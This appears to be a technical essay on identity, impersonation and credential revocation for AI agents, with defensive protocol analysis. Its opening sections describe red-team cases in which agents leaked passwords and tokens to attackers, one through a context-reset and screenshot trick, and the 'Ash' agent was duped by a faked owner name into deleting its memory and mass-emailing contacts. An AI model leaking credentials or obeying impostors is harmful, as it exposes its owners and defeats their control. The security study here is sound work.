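*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes how the identity company Okta tested whether agents give such credentials away. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's files, accounts and messaging apps. In one test, an agent had to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. It put its whole store of credentials, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token, into the email field, although nobody had asked for them. The agent used dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model released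 without the usual safety training.

In a second test, the testers told an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as an IT helpdesk administrator. The agent read a Wi-Fi password from the Mac's password store and sent it to the attacker over Telegram. The user had earlier clicked "always allow" for certain items in that store.

In the most elaborate test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had full access to a computer and took instructions from its owner over Telegram. Kirk and Daly assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The attacker asked the agent to fetch an OAuth token, which gives access to an online account, but not to show it in the chat, saying that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token in a window on the computer's screen. The attacker then sent a reset command, which erased the conversation from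 the agent's context, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent no longer had any record of what was on the screen, and it posted the screenshot in the chat.

These are individual cases without success rates, and Okta sells products for managing agent identities. Kirk and Daly also report that Claude models often recognised suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the chat, which probably explains why the attacker needed the reset. But the screenshot trick didn't require the model to ignore its training. Each step looked harmless by itself, so even a more careful model might not refuse.

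Kirk and Daly recommend limiting what agents can reach, since an agent cannot leak a secret it never had. Another defence is to make the leaked string useless by binding it to a key. The issuer writes a hash of the agent's public key into the token. For each request, the server then requires proof of possession, which means evidence that the sender holds the matching private key. If the token contains the hash *h* and the sender presents the public key *Q* and a signature *s* over the request *m*, the server accepts only if

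*Hash(Q) = h* and *Verify(Q, m, s) = yes*,

and if the issuer's signature on the token is valid as well.

Two internet standards put this into practice. Under RFC 8705, the agent connects by mutual TLS, and the server compares the hash in the token with the certificate the agent used to connect. Under RFC 9449, the agent sends each request with a short signed statement containing the request's address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. In both cases, the server refuses a thief who has only a copy of the token.

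Security then depends on the key. If the key is in a file that the agent can read, the attack that revealed the token may reveal the key too. A separate program or a chip can hold the key and return only signatures. That prevents copying, but an attacker who controls the agent can still make it request signatures until they lose control.

### From the holder to the session

An attacker can also impersonate an agent by forwarding its genuine proof of identity, without stealing its key. Suppose the payment agent visits a dishonest shop. That shop opens its own connection to an honest shop, claims to be payments.example.com and receives a challenge. It then presents this challenge to the agent as its own. If the agent signs only the random number in the challenge, the dishonest shop can forward the signature, and the honest shop accepts it because it was made with the agent's real key and is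 only seconds old.

Experts can miss this flaw. Needham and Schroeder published a well-known protocol in 1978, but it was 1995 before Gavin Lowe found that one participant could pose as another by relaying messages in this way. He fixed the protocol by adding a name to one of the messages. Including the shop's name in the text that the payment agent signs serves the same purpose.

Mutual TLS has this protection built in, because the agent signs the connection's opening messages, which include the server's certificate and the values from which both sides compute their encryption keys. A relay that opens two separate connections has two sets of opening messages, so a signature from one fails in the other. If the relay forwards every message unchanged, the agent and the honest shop end up with a shared key that the relay doesn't know, so it can only deliver or drop data it cannot read.

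This protection ends where the encrypted connection ends. Large websites often have a front-end machine that handles TLS and passes the verified name to the order server as an extra line in the request. If the front end does not delete such lines from incoming requests, anyone can add one with any name they choose.

A signature on the request itself remains intact when the request passes through the front end. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses a browser on behalf of its users, signs its requests this way. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, the agent publishes a directory of its public keys, which websites fetch to verify the signatures. This is proof of possession in actual use, but it relies on an old trust anchor. Websites depend on the public certificate authorities to know that the directory they fetch comes from OpenAI.

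In the RFC 9421 signature format, the signer chooses which parts of a request the signature covers. A website should require the signature to cover its own domain name, because otherwise a dishonest site that receives a signed request could forward it to that website. Cloudflare lists the ChatGPT agent as one that end users can control, so a valid signature shows which service sent a request but not which person asked for it.

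### From the identity to the reader

An identity check helps only if someone reads its result, and a language model may go by the most visible name instead. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers used six OpenClaw agents and tried to break them. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Owners and other participants talked to the agents on Discord, a chat service.

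The target was Ash, an agent that ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. A participant who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred such requests to Chris. The participant then changed their own display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the participant's Discord user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, didn't match Chris's, and refused again.

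The participant opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. In this channel Ash had no access to the earlier conversation, and it inferred from the display name and tone that the participant was its owner. It accepted an instruction to shut down and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people. The participant also renamed Ash and reassigned administrative access.

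The user ID was also available in the private channel, but Ash had nothing to compare it with. In the first channel, Ash had caught the impersonation attempt because this "Chris" had the same ID as the person it had just refused. Its standing instructions did not contain the owner's ID, so it had never had a way of recognising the real Chris.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without permanent IDs. Even on Discord, the model would have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's every time. It would be safer for the software around the model to compare the IDs and refuse owner-only commands from anyone else before the model sees them.

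This result comes from one agent on one model, and several researchers failed to pose as the owner before one found the gap. The same gap worked again after the two weeks, when a researcher posed as Chris, reported an invented emergency about a named person, and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its entire contact list. Both incidents involved a false human name, but an agent that accepts "Chris" without checking would presumably accept "payments.example.com" too.

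The matching ID would not have helped in Okta's Telegram test, because the attacker wrote from the owner's real account. The agent read the account name correctly, but the link between the credential and its holder had failed.

### How often web traffic carries a false name

A program that requests a web page usually names itself in a line of text called the user-agent string. As with a display name, it can write anything there. Security companies estimate how many of these names are false by checking whether each request came from a network address that the named AI company publishes for its crawlers.

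HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) examines two weeks of requests made in July 2025 under the names of 16 AI crawlers and scrapers. It classifies 5.7% of them as spoofed. For ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI uses when it fetches pages during a user's chat, the share was 16.5%, or about 2 million spoofed requests a day compared with 10.1 million genuine ones. Almost all the spoofed requests came from Microsoft's cloud network, which OpenAI also uses.

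HUMAN Security's classification may be too strict. Its three examples of false addresses just outside OpenAI's published ranges, 40.84.221.0, 74.7.35.0 and 74.7.36.0, all end in zero. Logging systems sometimes replace the last part of an address with zero for privacy. If that happened here, some genuine OpenAI traffic would count as false. HUMAN Security does not discuss this possibility and attributes the near matches to attackers who choose addresses close to the real ones.

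DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) gives much lower rates. The highest in February 2026 was nearly 2.4%, for requests that claimed to be PerplexityBot. The company counted 7.9 million false requests under the name ChatGPT-User, or roughly 1% of that name's traffic, judging by its share of the total. The two companies protect different websites and measured different months, but the gap between 1% and 16.5% is so large that differences in method probably explain some of it.

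An academic study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), also found low rates in the logs of a single institution. If at least 90% of a crawler's requests came from one network, the researchers treated requests from other networks as probably false. By this rule, 33 of 9,103 requests from "Googlebot" (0.4%) and 381 of 15,132 from "Baiduspider" (2.5%) were suspect. The institution may have filtered out many impostors beforehand. The rule would also miss impostors who rent a server in the same network as the real crawler, and HUMAN Security attributes most of the false ChatGPT-User traffic to such impostors.

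DataDome also sent requests with false agent names to about 700,000 of the most visited websites, and most returned the page. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because public pages are open to visitors under any name. A false name helps only where a site gives known agents something it denies other visitors, such as exemption from limits on automated traffic.

These figures all concern names that a program sends without proof. They don't measure how often somebody gets past a signature check. HUMAN Security exempts the ChatGPT agent from its findings because it signs its requests. Nobody has yet published comparable figures for false use of a registered agent identifier.

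### What SAGA proved

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built SAGA, a system that covers most of these links for agents that talk to each other. A user registers with a central service, the Provider, which confirms through an outside identity service that the user is a real person. The user then registers agents under names such as alice@company.com:calendar_agent. For each agent, the user sets a contact policy that specifies which agents may contact it and how often.

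Suppose Bob's agent B wants to contact Alice's agent A. The Provider checks A's policy and gives B one of the one-time public keys that Alice uploaded in advance. If *a* is the private half of that key and *b* is the private half of B's long-term access key, the public halves are *gᵃ* and *gᵇ*. Each agent combines its own private half with the other's public half, and both arrive at the same secret,

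*K = (gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ*,

which an eavesdropper who has seen only the public halves cannot compute. A then creates a token that contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and B's public access key, encrypts it with a key derived from *K*, and sends it to B. B attaches the token to every request, and A checks that the access key in it is the one registered to the agent on the other end of the mutual TLS connection.

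Syros and colleagues tested the system with eight hostile agents. One copied another agent's public details and the Provider's signature on them, and presented both as its own. The receiving agents rejected it because the signature covered the other agent's certificate, but the impostor had connected with its own. Another attacker presented a token that A had issued to someone else, and the access key did not match. The eighth attacker held a valid token of its own, and A accepted its requests until the token expired.

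That last result shows how much a thief with B's complete set of keys could do. Each one-time key yields one token, so the thief can send A at most

*requests = (one-time keys allowed by A's policy) × (requests per token)*

before Alice has to renew the allowance. With 15 keys, as in one of the policy examples, and 10 requests per token, as in the timing tests, the limit is 150 requests, unless Alice or Bob notices earlier. The thief can do the same to every other agent that accepts B. Smaller limits mean more trips to the Provider, but these cost little. With 10 requests per token, the protocol added less than 0.6% to the running time of the tasks that Syros and colleagues measured, since the language models took up nearly all of it.

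At NDSS, a security conference, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) presented formal models of *SAGA* in two verification tools, Verifpal and ProVerif. The designer describes what each participant sends and checks, and the tool treats cryptography as ideal, so that, for example, only the holder of a private key can produce a signature that verifies. The tool then searches for any sequence of steps by which an attacker with full control of the network could cause a forbidden outcome. The authentication requirement is usually that if A completes a session that appears to be with B, then B had already begun a session with A. ProVerif can prove this for any number of simultaneous sessions, which testing cannot do.

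Syros and colleagues report proofs of authentication, both when an agent registers and when agents communicate, and of the secrecy of what agents communicate. These results rule out the kind of flaw that Lowe found, as long as the model used in the proofs matches the protocol. They do not cover programming errors in the software that runs the protocol.

The proofs also rely on the design's assumptions that private keys and users' login details stay secret, that nobody can register an agent under another user's identity, and that the Provider follows the rules, though it may be curious about what it sees. Syros and colleagues explicitly exclude defence against prompt injection, the planting of hidden instructions in what an agent reads, from their aims. But a SAGA agent stores its private keys on its own machine. If it could be tricked into posting them, as Okta's agents were with their tokens,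 the protocol would authenticate whoever stole the keys, even while working exactly as proved.

Their claim to prevent Sybil attacks is also too strong. They base it on every agent having a unique, registered identifier, but one owner can have two hundred agents, each with its own identifier. Checking that each user is a real person helps more, because it makes all two hundred agents traceable to one owner, whom others can block with a single rule.

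*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) drops SAGA's assumption that the Provider is honest. In one attack, a compromised Provider ignores a failed identity check and admits a user who has no link to any real person. That user's agents then have valid credentials, but nobody can trace their actions to a real person. SAGA's design calls for an external certificate authority, but in the 2025 implementation the Provider ran it, so an attacker who compromised the Provider could also have issued false certificates.

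The strongest remedy that Laws and colleagues built spreads the Provider over several machines and requires a large enough group of them to agree on every operation. For the most common type of request, it handled roughly 1% as much traffic as the original Provider. Remedies with less overhead either monitor the Provider's logs, which kept about 95% of the original traffic, or have a few agents send it test requests, which kept about 85%. These are far more practical, but they detect a dishonest Provider only after it has begun to cheat, and an impostor may have finished its attack by then.

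### Two copies of one agent

If somebody copies the payment agent's weights (the numbers that make up its model), memory and private key to a second machine, both copies can send orders to the shop. All the orders carry valid signatures from one key under one name, and it is not obvious which copy is the impostor.

The definition of impersonation refers to an identifier that belongs to "another agent", but here both copies have some claim to be the agent. Neither resemblance nor age settles which copy is legitimate. The copies start out identical, and if the company moves its agent to a new server and forgets to switch off the old copy, the older one is the one that shouldn't be placing orders.

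Whether a running copy is an impostor depends on the company's permission, because the company registered the identifier and can choose which copies may use it. In a busy season it might run fifty copies under one name without any of them being an impostor. A copy run by a thief is an impostor from its first order, even if it is identical to the company's own. The definition can therefore be more exact. Let *U(I, t)* be the set of running copies and people that the registrant of identifier *I* permits to act under it at time *t*. Impersonation occurs when a relying party credits *I* with an act performed at time *t* by someone or something outside *U(I, t)*.

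Defining the agent by this set is better than defining it as whoever controls the key, because it accounts for the wrong done to a company whose key leaks. The shop cannot see the set, so it may need outside help to apply this definition. It can check control of the key by itself, which is an advantage in systems without any central authority. But if controlling the key made someone the agent, neither copy would be an impostor. A company whose key leaked would lose its name to the thief, or at least have to share it, which no company would accept for an account it pays for.

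An agent might also copy itself without its operator's permission. The copy is then an impostor, even though its parent gave it the key willingly. SAGA does not let an agent register its offspring, so the copy has to use its parent's name, keys and tokens. Syros and colleagues argue that this limits the copy to what the parent could do. That is true of access to other agents, because A counts the requests made with each token and both copies share the same allowance. But SAGA's restriction doesn't limit what the copy does on its own machine.

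If the company binds the agent's key to one machine, for instance by keeping it in a chip that never releases it, a second copy of the agent on another machine has the weights and the memory but cannot sign. As long as the chip withstands attempts to extract the key, every valid signature must have come through the first machine. This is less convenient for the company, which needs a new key whenever it moves the agent and a separate key for each copy it runs.

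A thief who has broken into the first machine can still have the second copy send that machine orders to sign, and the shop will see nothing unusual. The binding also doesn't help when a reader never asks for a signature. The copied memory contains supplier names, details of past orders and perhaps some passwords, and Ash accepted a false owner on much less evidence.

If the company runs only one copy of the agent, numbering the orders can at least reveal a second copy. The agent includes the next number in each order it signs, and the shop remembers the last number it received. Two copies working independently will eventually send orders with the same number. The shop then knows that somebody has duplicated the key, but it has to ask the company which order to refuse.

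## Suspended and revoked identifiers, and how they are replayed

When a company learns that someone has copied its payment agent's key, it needs every shop that accepts the key to stop doing so. A shop may keep accepting the thief's orders until it hears of the theft or the thief's credentials expire. During that time the thief can replay the credentials, which means presenting something that was once valid as if it still were. Attackers can also replay old messages, status reports and names.

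### Ending a credential and ending a name

A credential expires at a time the issuer wrote into it, so the shop's server only has to compare that time with its clock. Suspension, which is reversible, and revocation, which is permanent, withdraw trust before then, so the shop has to learn of them from someone else.

Suspension is useful because it can be reversed, so a company can order it on weak evidence. An order for two hundred desks at three in the morning may come from a thief using an agent's key, or from the agent itself after finding a good price. If permanent revocation is the only choice, staff will want to be sure before they act, and any thief keeps a working key while they investigate. RFC 5280 lets a certificate authority put a certificate on hold and release it later, but the industry rules for public web certificates forbid this.

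Agent designs differ on whether a suspended or revoked identity can become active again. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for agents that authenticate each other, defines the states active, suspended and revoked. A suspended agent can return, but if the recorded reason contains the word "security", somebody must explicitly override the suspension. A revoked identity can never be active again. However, the specification also requires a separate revocation list, whose entries may have an end date and can be deleted by hand by an operator. A shop that checks only the list could treat a revoked agent as valid again once its entry expires or is deleted.

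Ihsanullah's DNSid has no suspended state. An identity ends as either retired or revoked, and both are final. After a planned retirement, the agent's earlier signatures remain valid. A revocation comes with a reason, such as a compromised key, and anyone who relied on the agent's work from the affected period should treat it as suspect. For example, a shop that hasn't yet shipped an order the agent placed last week would want to know whether the identity was retired or revoked.

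Revoking a credential is also different from retiring an identifier. If the company revokes only the stolen key's certificate, payments.example.com can have a new key and certificate the same afternoon. Wang and colleagues build their design around this separation. In DNSid, the company may have to revoke the whole identity when an operational key is stolen, because a routine key change needs the old key's signature, which the thief can also produce. The replacement identity starts with an empty history, and Ihsanullah leaves a less drastic recovery method to future work.

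*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, offers finer control. A company can revoke the agent entirely, remove single permissions, cancel a delegation, or cancel everything a particular person or organisation authorised. The company or an agent higher in the chain of delegation must sign the order, because otherwise anyone could shut down a competitor's agent.

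### How a shop learns of a change

The oldest method is the revocation list. The certificate authority signs a list of the certificates it has revoked, and the shop downloads it from time to time. Each list includes the time the next one is due. Between downloads, the shop can check any number of orders without contacting anyone, but it will miss any certificates revoked since the last download.

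An online status check looks up one credential at the moment of use. For certificates, the usual protocol is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the authority returns a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. The answer can be very recent, but the authority learns which certificate the shop is checking and when. The authority must also stay online for every shop. In a variant called stapling, the certificate's holder fetches the signed answer and sends it with the certificate, so the shop doesn't have to look it up.

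A status list stores the same information more compactly. The issuer gives each credential one bit in a long row and sets that bit to 1 when it withdraws the credential. In the World Wide Web Consortium's Bitstring Status List, a row has at least 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes before compression. The shop downloads the whole row, so the issuer can't tell which credential the shop wanted to check. A second row can record suspensions.

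With pushed signals, the registry contacts the shop. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends the foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets one organisation notify others of security events almost immediately. In Singla's optional push service, the registry must start its first delivery attempt within five seconds of accepting a revocation. If the shop's server doesn't answer, the registry tries again after one, two and four seconds. If deliveries keep failing, the shop has to fall back on lists or live checks. Shops usually learn of revocations sooner with push, but a shop that receives no signal can't tell whether nothing has been revoked or a delivery has failed.

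The last method is to issue credentials that expire so soon that nobody needs to revoke them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains why this appeals to designers of agent systems. If a receiver can verify a token entirely offline, revoking it is extremely hard or impossible, because the receiver never contacts anyone who could report the change. If the token instead lasts only about five minutes, the agent must keep asking for new ones, and the issuer can refuse the next request. But every renewal delays the agent's work, and the issuer must always be available.

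*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares the problem to one in computer hardware. The cores of a processor keep private copies of shared memory, and when one core changes a value, the others must stop using their old copies. A shop's stored status report is such a copy. The comparison is useful because engineers have long known the options: notify everyone who holds a copy, make every reader check before using one, or let copies expire. Each option adds messages, adds waiting time or reduces accuracy. None of the methods above can withdraw the root key, since no higher key exists to sign the notice.

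### The web moves away from online checks

Public certificate authorities have begun to abandon online revocation checks (OCSP) after offering them for many years. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules for web certificates, voted in August 2023 to make OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* reports that the decision took effect in March 2024 and also provided for short-lived certificates.

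Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service in 2025, following the timetable it published in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. On 7 May it stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates and began refusing requests for certificates that require stapling. It waited until all the certificates with OCSP addresses had expired, then shut the service down on 6 August. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since the operator could see which website a visitor at a particular network address was opening.

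Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. The CA/Browser Forum agreed in 2025 to reduce the maximum in stages, from 398 days to 47 days by 2029. Let's Encrypt is cutting its own certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45, and heise online's *Web PKI* reports that anyone could choose to order the shorter certificates from 13 May 2026. Encryption Consulting, which sells certificate services, says one of the optional certificate profiles changed to 45 days on that date. Feisty Duck advises people who want better security to use six-day certificates.

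These changes are of limited help to agents. Forty-five days, or even six, is far too long to leave a stolen payment key in use. Browser makers condense the revocation lists and send them to their users, but most server software and programming libraries don't check any list unless an engineer configures them to.

Many agent certificates also fall outside the web's rules. Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features* announced that from February 2026 its default certificates would no longer be marked for use by the client in a connection. An agent that identifies itself through mutual TLS is the client, so it will often need a certificate from a private authority, which can set any lifetime and need not publish a revocation list.

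*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) takes the opposite approach to the web and recommends an OCSP check on every interaction with an agent, not just at the start of a session. It also recommends that authorities update their OCSP responses within 60 seconds of a revocation. Certificates in the draft last 1 to 24 hours for single-task agents and up to 365 days for permanent ones. When a certificate lasts that long, the status check is almost the only way to keep it from being accepted after it has been revoked.

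This may be reasonable. A shop about to ship forty chairs can wait for a lookup that would annoy someone reading the news, and the lookup doesn't expose any private person's browsing history. But the company's trading partners may be secret, and whoever answers the status checks can work out which shops its agent deals with and how often.

### When the status service does not answer

A shop that cannot reach the status service can accept the order anyway (soft-fail) or refuse it (hard-fail). Browsers that used OCSP mostly soft-failed. Lookups often failed for harmless reasons, such as an overloaded server or a hotel network that blocked everything until the guest logged in, and very few of the affected certificates had been revoked. A browser that refused every such connection would have seemed broken, and its users would have switched to another.

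An attacker may be able to cause the failure. Someone who has a stolen website key and controls the victim's network can also block the status lookup. In 2012 Adam Langley, then at Google, compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. A thief who sends false orders from far away has a harder job, because they would have to cut the shop off from the status service or overload the service. But a criminal with a rented network of hijacked computers can overload a public service without much difficulty.

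A status service that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. A shop that checks every order and refuses those it cannot check would turn away every agent during those hours. If all the shops in a namespace follow this rule, anyone who can knock out the registry can stop trade across the whole namespace without stealing a key.

For many purchases, the shop can accept the order provisionally and hold it until the service returns, because nothing irreversible happens until the goods ship. This doesn't work for transactions that complete at once, such as a bank transfer or the release of a confidential file, so the shop has to decide in advance which loss it would rather risk.

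During an outage, Singla requires sensitive operations to be refused. Ihsanullah lets a shop apply its own policy, but the shop must keep that decision separate and may not record the agent as verified. Microsoft's specification lists "fail closed" as a design principle, but it only requires the handshake to check that an agent is registered and active "if a registry is available". An engineer could reasonably read this as permission to skip the check during an outage.

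*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports one of the few tests of hard-fail. The broker is a program that checks an agent's certificate before carrying out its commands on a cloud platform. It polled a revocation service every five seconds and could rely on each answer for five seconds. In 1,000 simulated cases in which the broker lost contact with the service, it refused every request once the stored answer had expired. When the service was reachable, a revocation took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. The average is about half the polling interval, as expected if revocations happen at random moments between polls. These figures come from a single broker that all commands had to pass through. Independent shops share no such broker, so the delay at each will depend on its own settings.

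### The exposure window

The exposure window is the longest time someone can use a stolen or revoked credential. Its length depends on how status information reaches the shop. In a common arrangement, the agent proves its identity to a token service, which checks the agent's status and issues an access token. The shop then accepts the token until it expires, without checking the agent's status again.

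Suppose a thief copies the agent's key at time 0. The company notices and decides to revoke after a detection delay *D*. The registry needs a further publication delay *P* before its public record shows the change. Just before that moment, the token service may have fetched the old record, which says the agent is in good standing and which the service may keep for the status-cache lifetime *C*. In the last second of that period the thief can still get a new token, and it works for the token lifetime *L*. The exposure window is therefore

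*W = D + P + C + L*.

With a detection delay of 120 minutes, a publication delay of 10, a status cache of 60 and a token lifetime of 60, the window is 120 + 10 + 60 + 60 = 250 minutes. The thief is still spending the company's money during the last 130 of those minutes, after the company has decided to revoke.

Suppose the company's engineers improve everything except detection. The registry publishes within 1 minute, the token service looks up the status afresh each time, and tokens last 5 minutes. The window is now 120 + 1 + 0 + 5 = 126 minutes, of which only 6 come after the decision. The engineers have cut the delay under their control by 95%, but the whole window by only half.

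Detection now accounts for 120 of the 126 minutes. Removing the other 6 would shorten the window by less than 5%, while noticing the theft in one hour instead of two would cut it almost in half. The company therefore gains more from alerts on unusual orders, confirmations sent to a person, or numbered orders that reveal a second copy than from a faster registry. This conclusion depends on slow detection. If an automatic alarm caught the theft after 2 minutes, the first arrangement would still leave the thief 132 minutes, nearly all of them due to slow distribution.

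The formula gives the worst case, which changes under other arrangements. If the shop itself looks up the status with every order, the token lifetime drops out of the formula, as long as tokens last longer than the other delays. If the token service belongs to the registry and receives revocations directly, the status cache drops out instead.

GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for a product that manages agents' access, describes how an administrator can suspend an agent or permanently revoke it, and calls revocation a "kill switch". Both actions block new delegations immediately, but existing tokens remain valid until they expire. Servers can verify a token from its signature without contacting another system, so they don't check whether the agent has since been suspended or revoked. If an administrator revokes a payment agent at 14:00 and it received a one-hour token at 13:59,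 the token works until 14:59. GDP Labs states this openly and advises short token lifetimes, but the term "kill switch" may well lead an administrator who revokes an agent during an attack to believe that the attack is over.

A 2025 breach suggests how long detection can take in practice. Hundreds of companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to their customer records at Salesforce. According to Okta, attackers used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August to copy data from more than 700 organisations, and Drift revoked the tokens on 20 August. The difference between 130 and 6 minutes hardly matters compared with that delay of about twelve days, or roughly 17,000 minutes.

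Okta, which sells tools for coordinated revocation, concludes that companies need to share revocation signals in real time. Most of the copying seems to have ended two or three days before Drift revoked anything, so faster signals would have prevented little of it. But they could have helped Cloudflare, which heard about the breach only on 23 August, to replace the 104 of its API tokens that were in the stolen records sooner.

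Minutes may also be the wrong unit for limiting a fast agent's token. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* gives the number of unauthorised operations as *V = v × L*, where *v* is operations per minute and *L* is the token lifetime in minutes. With a five-minute token, a thief who places two orders a minute can place 10. At 5,000 operations a minute, which Okta quotes as the pace of AI agents, the same token allows 25,000. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* therefore recommends credentials that work for a fixed number of operations. This limits the damage from one token at any speed, but a thief who also has the key can keep requesting new tokens until the issuer learns of the theft.

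### Delegated tokens and accepted jobs

Revoking the payment agent's credential may not stop the work it has delegated. It might have given a second agent a restricted token to arrange delivery. With some formats, the holder of a token can narrow its permissions and pass it on without contacting the issuer. If the company then revokes the payment agent's credential, the delivery agent's token still verifies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls this problem "largely unsolved", because there is no clear mechanism for communicating a revocation down a chain of offline tokens.

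One remedy is a heartbeat. The delivery agent's credential stays valid only while its parent keeps supplying fresh signed proofs that it is still authorised. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), an earlier design called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials uses this method to limit how long a revoked agent's descendants stay active, provided its assumptions about clocks and keys hold. The delay can add up along the chain. If each agent receives proofs every five minutes, and only from the agent directly above it, the third agent below the revoked one may stay active for fifteen minutes.

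Singla requires the registry to revoke all descendants within 15 seconds of the company's request, and all copies of the registry must match within 60 seconds overall. This works if shops consult the registry.

Revoking an agent does not by itself stop orders that the shop has already accepted. If the shop accepts an order at noon and the company revokes the agent at one o'clock, the warehouse will still ship the chairs at four, because it doesn't check tokens. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes tracking everything that came from the original permission, including derived tokens and jobs in progress. Its protocol treats the revocation of one token as evidence that one path is closed, and marks every other path as open or unknown until there is evidence about it too. A shop can get much of the benefit by checking the agent's status again just before the goods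 leave. Otherwise, the exposure window also includes the time between acceptance and shipping.

### What the agent designs require

The designs set very different limits on the delay before a revocation takes effect. *AIP* (2026) is a proposal for delegation between agents, separate from Singla's protocol of the same name. Its first version has no revocation and relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour.

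| Design | How the relying party learns of a revocation | Delay the design allows | If the status is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla, low-risk operations | Signed revocation list | About 15 minutes | Refuse once the last list has expired |
| Singla, sensitive operations | Live check on every request | Up to 60 seconds, until all copies of the registry agree | Refuse |
| Sharif | OCSP check, recommended for every interaction | 60 seconds for the authority to update its answer | Refuse, because every check must succeed |
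| Ihsanullah (DNSid) | Status service, before each new interaction | Set by the relying party | Do not treat the agent as verified |
| Microsoft (AgentMesh) | Registry lookup during the handshake | 15 minutes by default, while the result is stored | Unclear; the check applies if a registry is available |
| *AIP* | No status check | Up to one hour, until the token expires | Does not arise |

Nobody has published measurements of how quickly a revocation reaches independent relying parties under any of these requirements, and *AIP* was evaluated on a single machine.

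### Replaying an old message

In the simplest replay, the attacker records a genuine order and sends it again. A fresh challenge from the shop prevents this but requires an extra round trip each time.

Many protocols avoid the round trip by having the agent put the time and a unique random number (a nonce) into the signed message. The shop rejects messages more than *w* seconds old and stores the nonces of all newer ones. If it receives *r* messages per second, it stores about *r × w* nonces. At 200 messages a second and a limit of 300 seconds, that is 60,000, which a modern server can easily handle. A shop with several servers must share the stored nonces among them, because otherwise an attacker can use the same message once on each. The shared lookup adds little delay. In the tests reported in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, reserving a nonce took 3.2 milliseconds.

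An attacker can repeat an order for a few minutes if the shop checks only its timestamp. Checking only a nonce prevents this, but the shop must then store every nonce forever. With neither check, the attacker can repeat the order until the credentials expire. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that A2A, a widely backed protocol for passing tasks between agents, did not enforce expiry of access tokens. Some remained valid for hours, so an attacker could repeat a delegated step such as a hotel reservation. In ACP, a similar protocol, short token lifetimes were recommended but optional.

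### Replaying a revoked credential

The attacker reuses a revoked credential in a new order. The order has a fresh timestamp and nonce, so defences against old messages don't help. The shop doesn't detect the revocation because it is checking a list it downloaded an hour ago, before the issuer revoked the credential.

Short lifetimes help no matter what the attacker has stolen, because the shop needs only a clock to enforce them. Key-bound tokens, such as those defined in RFC 9449, help only against someone who copied the token without the key. They don't stop an attacker who has stolen the key, which is a common reason companies revoke credentials, or a suspended agent that still has its own key and keeps trying to place orders. Only expiry or fresh status information stops these two.

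An attacker may also look for the shop that is slowest to learn of revocations. If most shops check the registry live but one uses yesterday's list, a credential revoked since then still works at that shop. The company therefore has to know the delay at every shop where its agent can spend money, even though it controls none of these shops.

### Replaying an old status report

Status reports are signed, so an attacker can't forge one, but an old "good" report still has a valid signature. With stapling, the certificate's holder supplies the report. A thief can fetch one shortly before the company notices the theft and attach it to every order until the report expires. A short expiry time limits this. Singla's revocation lists, for example, may be at most 15 minutes old.

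An expiry time on a status report doesn't reveal that the registry has reverted to an earlier state. Suppose a company revokes its payment agent at 14:00, the registry's database fails at 15:00, and the operators restore the backup from midnight. The registry then signs new reports that carry the correct current time but list the agent as active. They pass an expiry check even though their data is fifteen hours old.

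Microsoft's specification is vulnerable to this problem because its revocation check treats any agent not on the list as not revoked. If a restored list is missing current entries, the check silently readmits the agents in those entries. DNSid requires a report that the agent is active, so a missing record would not readmit a revoked agent, but a restored record marked "active" would still pass.

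The remedy is a version number inside the signed record that only ever rises. The shop stores the highest version it has seen, *v_last*, and accepts a record with version *v* only if

*v ≥ v_last* and *now < expiry time*,

and if the signature is valid. After the restored backup, the registry would issue version 812 to a shop that had already seen version 840, and the shop would refuse it. Singla's lists carry a sequence number that makes this comparison possible. The registry's operators would have to recover the missing revocations, for instance from a public log, before shops accepted its reports again. This means an outage, but an outage is visible, whereas a quiet return of revoked agents is not.

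A shop that has never dealt with the registry has no stored version number to compare, and a shop that restores its own backup may lose the one it had. Both need a second source, such as the log.

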